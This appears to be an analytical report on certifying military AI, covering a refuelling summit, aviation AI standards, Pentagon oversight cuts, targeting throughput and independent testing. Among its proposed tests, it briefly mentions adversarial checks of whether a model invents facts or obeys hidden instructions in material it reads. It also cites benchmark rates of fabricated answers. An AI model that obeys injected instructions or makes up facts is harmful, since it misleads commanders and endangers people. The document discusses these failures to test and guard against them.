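A monitor can still enforce some limits on a weapon, such as a ban on firing outside a marked area or after a set time. These limits are useful, but they don't prevent the weapon from hitting a school bus inside the area. The fallback is also less clear. Holding fire is usually the safe choice, but not for a missile defence battery under real attack.

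### The refuelling summit

In June 2021 the US military airworthiness community held a two-day virtual summit to try to agree on how to certify one learned function. Officials from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and FAA attended. So did representatives of Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Aurora Flight Sciences, Purdue University, the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy. Participants discussed a hypothetical case, which allowed competing companies to speak openly. Costello and Adams wrote the account of the summit.

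The case was an uncrewed aircraft taking fuel from a tanker in flight. The tanker trails a hose ending in a basket called a drogue, and the receiving aircraft must push a probe into it. A network would find the drogue in camera images over the last 5 to 20 feet. Uncrewed aircraft had already shown they could refuel this way, in a NASA and DARPA study in 2006 and with the X-47B in 2015, but under temporary clearances with extra precautions. The summit's participants wanted a route to a permanent clearance and assumed that no human would be supervising.

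The participants agreed to surround the network with conventional software:

- Satellite navigation and conventional code bring the aircraft to a waiting position behind the drogue.
- A monitor enforces a keep-out zone around the tanker throughout.
- The network may guide the aircraft only inside a "corridor of autonomy", a defined volume behind the tanker, and only towards a drogue within that volume.
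- After contact, the aircraft pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet to start the fuel, then backs out the same way.

The corridor works like an operating envelope for the network and protects well against the worst outcome, a collision with the tanker. It offers less protection if the network misjudges the drogue's position inside the corridor, which could cause a missed contact or perhaps a damaged hose. To address such errors, the participants recommended adapting Europe's W-shaped process alongside existing software standards. A working group of the National Airworthiness Council endorsed the results. The summit showed that engineers from all three services and their main suppliers could agree on a design, though it did not certify an aircraft.

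### Rating the pilot's interventions

While a human still supervises the software, testers can use the human's interventions as evidence. Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot, proposed a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). It follows the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have long used to rate how an aircraft handles by answering yes-or-no questions.

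If the pilot had to step in, the tester asks whether the flight could continue normally and whether anyone was in danger, and uses the answers to place the intervention in one of three bands. A rating of 1 or 2 means the pilot prevented only an inconvenience, 3 or 4 minor damage or injury, and 5 or 6 major damage, serious injury or death. The higher rating in each band means the pilot had to improvise because no existing procedure fitted.

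This distinction is the best part of the scale, because a fault that a checklist can handle is one that somebody foresaw, while improvisation suggests that the aircraft still needs human judgement. Joslin also wants testers to check whether each intervention was justified, since a nervous pilot can make a sound system look bad. The ratings could support a decision to widen an evidence-based licence. But a run of flights without interventions is still subject to the 3/*n* rule, and the scale works only if a human can take over in time.

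### Civil standards in late 2026

Military certifiers borrowed DO-178C from civil aviation, but they do not yet have a finished civil standard to borrow for software that learns. The closest candidate is a joint document that SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. The committee began work in 2019. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

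The first edition will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. These limits are sensible for a first civil standard, but they exclude much of what a military certifier needs, since an enemy will attack the system and tired people will operate it. The edition also leaves out reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which is a common way to train AI for air combat. EUROCAE plans a report on that subject for mid-2027.

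The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first.

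EASA's draft guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA published a concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper was still a proposed issue in September, when EASA described it to Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

In *Technical Discipline*, a page about its AI research, the FAA accepts that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems. It has agreed methods with individual applicants, such as Collins, and left general standards for later. A military authority could do the same now, starting with functions that a monitor can keep within safe limits.

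## Could an independent certifier work in a military that wants AI quickly?

An independent certifier could work for some military AI, but probably not in the Pentagon as it stood in late 2026. Its leaders had made speed the priority, cut the office that oversees weapons testing, and given one board the power to waive many testing rules. A certifier would also have to decide what to certify, because there is no agreed requirement for software that picks targets or answers a commander's questions as basic as the requirement that an aircraft not crash.

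### What would a certificate cover?

Maven, an AI project the Pentagon began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video. As of 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) calls these the latest public figures.

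It is hard to say what score should count as a pass, even if 60 per cent seems too low. That figure does not separate tanks that the software missed from buses that it called tanks, and the second mistake is much worse in a strike. Even with separate error rates, the share of flags that are right would depend on where the software was used. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. At a military base where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. In a city where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so only 27 per cent are right. A certificate would therefore have to name the task and the setting, as Tate's licences do.

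Language models are even harder to certify, because the same model may summarise reports, draft orders and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a good score on factual questions would still be weak evidence that a model can rank targets.

The certificate would have to cover the operators too. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot did one job and had been tested for decades. The batteries ran mostly automatically, and their crews had learned to trust the outputs. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Defense Science Board task force, which concluded that the crews could not challenge the sensor data when the battery's built-in assumptions no longer fitted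 the situation. A certifier would have had to test crew and battery together, in situations where the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat, to catch this weakness.

The faster AI recommends targets, the less time reviewers have to check each one. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Intelligence officials want to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Checking each decision for ten minutes would take about 167 people working without a break, while checking each for 20 seconds would take six. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli reviewers spent 20 seconds on each person flagged by a system called Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting. A certificate could cap the number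 of recommendations per reviewer per hour, much as an aircraft's limits include a top speed.

No certificate could settle whether a particular strike is lawful. US doctrine requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves the strike. Software may correctly identify a tank parked beside a hospital, but whether hitting it is lawful depends on facts that nobody had when the certifier ran the tests. The data can also be wrong. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. A certified model working from the same data could also have recommended the school as a target.

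### Rules that the Pentagon can waive

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in January. The department wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The department justifies this by saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

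If the Pentagon created a certifier through its own policy, the board could therefore waive the certificate. Only Congress could prevent that, so ARI has good reason to take its proposal there. Military airworthiness also rests largely on department policy, but decades of crashes have shown why it is needed, and the pilots it protects belong to the services that enforce it. Apart from victims of friendly fire, the people most at risk from a bad targeting model are outside the US military and have no say in its procedures.

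President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), orders agencies both to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to assure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its public text sets no deadline for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry say that it requires agencies to do so within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. It sets no pass marks and, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, puts no single office in charge of assurance.

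One clause would help a certifier a great deal by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Airworthiness depends on the same control over configuration, since a certificate means little if the vendor can quietly replace the tested model.

The Pentagon already has a review process for AI weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version requires a group of senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)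 reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

This review is a poor substitute for a certifier. The officials who sign are senior leaders in policy, acquisition and the military, not independent engineers. The directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from review, probably including missile batteries like Patriot. It also applies only to weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a person, such as Maven, mostly falls outside the review.

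NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 review presumably still applies.

### Too few testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees testing under realistic combat conditions. It is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent certifier, because major weapons programmes need its approval by law for their operational test plans. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing recovered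 to 45 by September. The office also closed two directorates, including one for emerging technologies.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing testing or being cancelled. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from about two.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the staff cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO reported no case of this. Hegseth removed most of the people who carried out DOT&E's statutory duties while leaving the duties themselves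 in place, so a legal mandate would not be enough to protect a certifier.

The team responsible for AI is much smaller. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

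For that report, GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects about the Pentagon's nonbinding responsible-AI guidelines. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, a mildly reassuring sign that they had looked for them. Ten projects cannot represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Still, if project staff do not know whether monitoring will happen, a certifier could not count on getting the evidence it needs to renew or withdraw an approval.

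The responsible-AI team is also poorly placed to object to a system. It belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Under the January strategy, the office must act as a "Wartime CDAO" and measure how quickly units adopt AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who now also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Anyone on the team who objected would be working for the official whose board can waive the rule behind the objection. Britain avoided this problem in aviation by putting its Military Aviation Authority outside the chain of command.

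Congress has tried to add capacity. The defence act for fiscal 2026 authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for AI oversight. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of the three, though all their deadlines had passed. The act also called for a defence AI institute at a university, but it would do training and basic research, not testing.

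### Would waiting for approval cost lives?

A system cannot protect anyone until certifiers approve it. If new software can spot an incoming drone a few seconds sooner, soldiers may die during the review.

The concern that an independent certifier would slow fielding is serious, but testing is often blamed for delays that have other causes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that programmes regularly start with unrealistic plans, and that tests then expose the problem. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so a few months of testing would not be the main reason they are slow. However, this evidence comes from big weapons programmes, so it is less reassuring for software meant to arrive within 30 days.

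Forces can keep using the approved version of a model while certifiers test the next one. During that time they lack only the new version's improvements, which usually matter much less than having the software at all. An exception for urgent missions would matter most for a first version, because forces would have no earlier version to use while they wait.

A certifier could also grade its approvals by risk. A model that drafts meeting notes needs little beyond a security check. One that sorts images for analysts could be approved first for a few kinds of object in one region, then for wider use if it performs well. One that ranks targets for strikes would need full trials with its operators. Many of the 378 reported uses are probably low-risk, so grading would free the few available testers to work on systems that could kill people.

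Certification might even speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that troops avoid systems they do not trust, and that commanders field systems that have passed a test they believe in.

### Should operators decide what to trust?

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) argues that engineers should not have the final say on which AI to trust. Plummer, a former Army officer, works at ARI, the same group that wants mandatory certification. If engineers define trust, Plummer expects systems that are secure but brittle, or that never reach the field because nobody can prove them safe. If lawyers define it, Plummer expects the Pentagon to buy systems that make it easy to blame someone afterwards. Plummer cites radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

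Plummer wants Congress to require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use. Operators would judge whether the system works when communications are poor, reduces their mental load, fits with their other equipment and fails gracefully. The Pentagon would weigh their answers alongside cybersecurity and operational testing. The Chief Digital and AI Officer, reporting directly to the secretary, would settle conflicts between these standards and could hold back a system that operators did not trust.

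Operators are well placed to judge most of these things, and a certifier should want their evidence. They are much less able to judge accuracy, because an analyst who accepts a wrong identification may never find out, and fluent, precise answers can earn trust they don't deserve. The Patriot crews trusted their system. A certifier should therefore count an operator's refusal to use a system heavily against approval, but should not approve a system on an operator's confidence alone. Plummer's choice of arbiter also looks worse than it did in 2025, because the January strategy has since given that office the job of speeding up adoption.

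### Can a certificate keep up with new models?

Leading AI companies update their models every few months. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every three months, a certifier would face 32 new models a year, each with many possible uses.

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval but still require a separate, independent evaluation of what a model can do, under what conditions and how it fails. The security approval, called authority to operate, can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. They would make provisional approval the default for fast-changing models, followed by continuous monitoring. They argue that a model should not be used in a targeting cell unless its accuracy has been demonstrated against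 human analysts.

Their evaluation would have three parts, with the adversarial tests repeated for each new version:

- Testers would compare the model's target recognition with that of human analysts, using classified operational data.
- They would try to make the model invent facts or obey hidden instructions in the material it reads.
- They would measure how carefully operators check the model's output at the speed of real operations.

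The first part is easier than it may seem. Misidentifications are common enough to measure by testing, whereas crashes are too rare to measure by test flying. If two versions of a model each identify a proportion *p* of *n* independent test images correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 84 per cent accuracy, 2,600 images per version give a margin of about 2 percentage points. A gap as wide as the one between Maven and the analysts would show up in a few dozen images.

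Once people have labelled the images, a computer can run such a test quickly, so a certifier could realistically repeat it for every version. The images would have to resemble those from the current war, and the certifier would have to keep them secret so that vendors could not train on them. Trials with operators take longer, so the certifier could save them for versions whose test results or behaviour had changed noticeably.

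### What if vendors test their own products?

Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products. They propose independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, and suggest building it around MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Independent testers may have trouble getting access to the models' data and algorithms. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of GAO's October report, mentions an Air Force complaint that companies weren't transparent about either in their proprietary models.

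Civil aviation shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer does much of the regulator's work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing expanded what MCAS could do, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. A U.S. House committee concluded in 2020 that the delegation created conflicts of interest.

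The FAA delegates partly because it doesn't have the staff to do all the work itself. A military certifier with a few dozen people and eight fast-moving vendors would be under even more pressure to delegate. It could reasonably let vendors run many of the tests, as long as its own staff chose the test data, judged the results and learned of every change to the models.
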